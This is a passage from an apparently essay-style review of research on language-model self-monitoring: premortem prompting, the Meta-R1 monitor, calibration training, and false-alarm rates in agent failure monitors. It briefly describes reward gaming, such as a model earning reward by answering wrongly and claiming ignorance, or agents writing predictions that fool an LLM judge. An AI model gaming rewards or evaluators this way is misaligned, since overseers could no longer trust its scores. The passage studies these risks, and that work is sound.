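The advantage of using a reviewer from another model family fits Tan and colleagues' finding that models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. But the paper's title attributes the advantage to the reviewer's capability, so a more capable reviewer from the same family might have done as well.

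### Premortems

A premortem draws out more criticisms of a plan, and it also counters what Kahneman and Klein describe as the gradual suppression of doubts when an organisation commits to one. A model working alone has no colleagues to discourage it from objecting, so only the first benefit is likely to carry over.

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list the harms an answer might cause, analyse the consequences, and then write an answer that avoided those harms. They tested three small models on 2,652 harmful requests involving medicine, law and finance, and other language models rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating was 3.22 with no special instruction, 2.62 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.19 with the list of harms. Naming specific harms seems to help more than a general reminder to be safe, as in the kitchen experiment.

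Kim and colleagues call this premortem reasoning, but they asked the models what might go wrong instead of telling them that something already had. So the experiment doesn't test whether treating failure as certain helps a model think of more problems. Because the test included only harmful requests, it also can't show how often the method makes a model reject reasonable ones.

A premortem is useful only if it lists the problems that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability using forecasts of 59 basketball games. A small model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the factual questions it expected its forecasts to disagree on. It then wrote nine forecasts for each game from the same reports, and the researchers extracted the questions on which the forecasts did disagree. For one game, the model had predicted that free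 throws might be decisive. One point its forecasts disagreed on was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

The model's list of predicted disagreements overlapped with the list of real ones less than it would have if the researchers had mixed the two lists and divided them at random. This is a demanding comparison because random division makes the lists interchangeable. The result shows that the predictions differed systematically from the real disagreements, not that they were worse than blind guesses. A disagreement between forecasts also isn't the same as a reason for failure. Even so, a model's list of possible problems may leave out questions that its own conclusion will depend on.

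### Interrupting a line of reasoning

Experts check their work at planned moments, but something odd can also interrupt them, as the heat and quiet interrupted the officer in the burning house. In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a system that interrupts a reasoning model. Based on Nelson and Narens's object level and meta-level, the system has one model work on a mathematics problem while a much smaller one monitors it.

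The software divides the reasoning trace into passages and calculates how often certain words appear:

ρ = N / |C|

Here N is the number of listed words in the passage and |C| is its length in tokens. One list includes "wait" and "alternatively", which can indicate that the model keeps changing its approach. Another includes "let" and "assume", which often appear in calculations. If ρ exceeds a threshold, the small model checks the passage for the matching kind of error. It also runs a full check if too many passages go by without one. When the small model finds an error, the software inserts its advice into the trace.

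With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 3-billion-parameter monitor, average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 84.0% to 87.0%, and token use fell by 31%. But the system also judges each problem's difficulty in advance, chooses a strategy and limits the length of the reasoning. In a version with a smaller monitor, removing only the monitoring stage reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5% on one set and from 94.5% to 93.8% on another.

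Monitoring therefore seems to have helped a little. Dong and colleagues removed the word counts and the regular checks together, so the experiment can't show whether unusual wording is a better reason to interrupt than elapsed time. The regular checks are closer to the surgeon's five-minute limit because they don't depend on signs of doubt. They may matter more when a model is confidently wrong and never writes "wait".

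### Training with feedback

The survey of metacognition by Liu and colleagues cites evidence that training can help people, even children as young as three, judge their own knowledge more accurately. Developers can train models in a similar way by rewarding confidence that matches accuracy.

The Brier score described earlier could serve as the penalty. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 99% gives 0.29. Stating the actual chance of being right gives the lowest average penalty, so training should favour it, provided the model has some information about which answers are likely to be right.

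Park and colleagues trained models on a simpler task, judging whether they know an answer. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its connections, scored each copy on trivia questions, and moved the original towards the copies that scored best. In a separate prompt, they asked each copy whether it knew the answer.

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 points | 1 point |
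| Answer is wrong | 0 points | 1 point |

The researchers also rewarded right answers because a model rewarded only for accurate self-assessment could get full reward by answering everything wrongly and saying that it didn't know. Under their scoring, a model with probability p of being right earns on average 2p points if it claims to know and 1 point if it doesn't. It should therefore claim to know whenever p is above 50%, a threshold that is reasonable for trivia but far too low for a drug dose.

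Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's sensitivity from 0.29 to 1.02, on the same measure by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.95. Its accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, but better answers don't explain the whole effect, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point. The improvement also extended to made-up facts that a model had learned before this training, so the model wasn't just learning which trivia topics were easy. Still, about 30% of the answers that the trained 3B model claimed to know were wrong.

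Trivia largely meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning a skill. The models' confidence already contained some information about which answers were right, and the training gave quick, clear feedback based on a reliable answer key. The models improved at the kind of self-knowledge that Kahneman and Klein found lacking in experts. Experts may lack it partly because few of them get feedback thousands of times on whether their confidence was justified.

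Other training can give feedback that is just as quick and clear but doesn't track what happens in the world. Kim and colleagues also trained models to list harms, but their reward came from an automatic moderation score for the final answer, which can't show whether the advice would have hurt anyone. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict how a tool or user will respond, which could improve their expectations. But it reports that a language model acting as judge could give high scores to meaningless predictions. An agent trained on those scores might learn to write expectations that score well but are useless for spotting a faulty result.

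Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one example, a physician's hunches about which patients would develop typhoid came true because he was spreading the disease himself. More practice doesn't help in such an environment. A nurse learns from a blood test whether a baby was infected, and a model learning to notice infections would need the same kind of feedback, including for babies who turned out to be healthy.

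### When most alarms are false

Even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms if problems are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and 1% of them contain a problem. A monitor that catches 90% of problems will flag 90 of the 100 bad steps. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, it will produce 990 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, will be real.

To make half of the alarms real while still catching 90% of problems, the monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%. Alternatively, a second monitor could check every alarm. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm 81 of the real alarms and 99 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms will be real. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first monitor, as another copy of the same model might, it will help much less.

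The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. The model achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On one set of questions, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points.

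The researchers explain the results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that interventions rescue, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that they spoil. In a pilot on household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones, which implies a gain in success rate of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same interventions would have reduced its success rate by 22 points.

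The CONCERN trial suggests a gentler way to use a warning. The hospital system only showed clinicians a warning based on nurses' extra checks and left the decision to them. Similarly, when something is wrong, an agent might reread a file or repeat a test more often than usual without mentioning a problem. Software could show this change to a person and let the agent continue.

For language models, this is still an analogy. Vasudev and colleagues showed that an agent's steps can help predict failure, and *PrefixGuard* (2026) proposes an alarm that learns warning signs from records of past runs. But these records also contain error messages and other evidence that a task is going badly, so a monitor may predict failure without detecting anything like a nurse's concern. To test the analogy more directly, researchers could plant a hidden fault in half of an agent's tasks, then remove the tools'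 replies and the agent's comments from the record. They could then see whether the remaining pattern of checking and rereading reveals which tasks had the fault.
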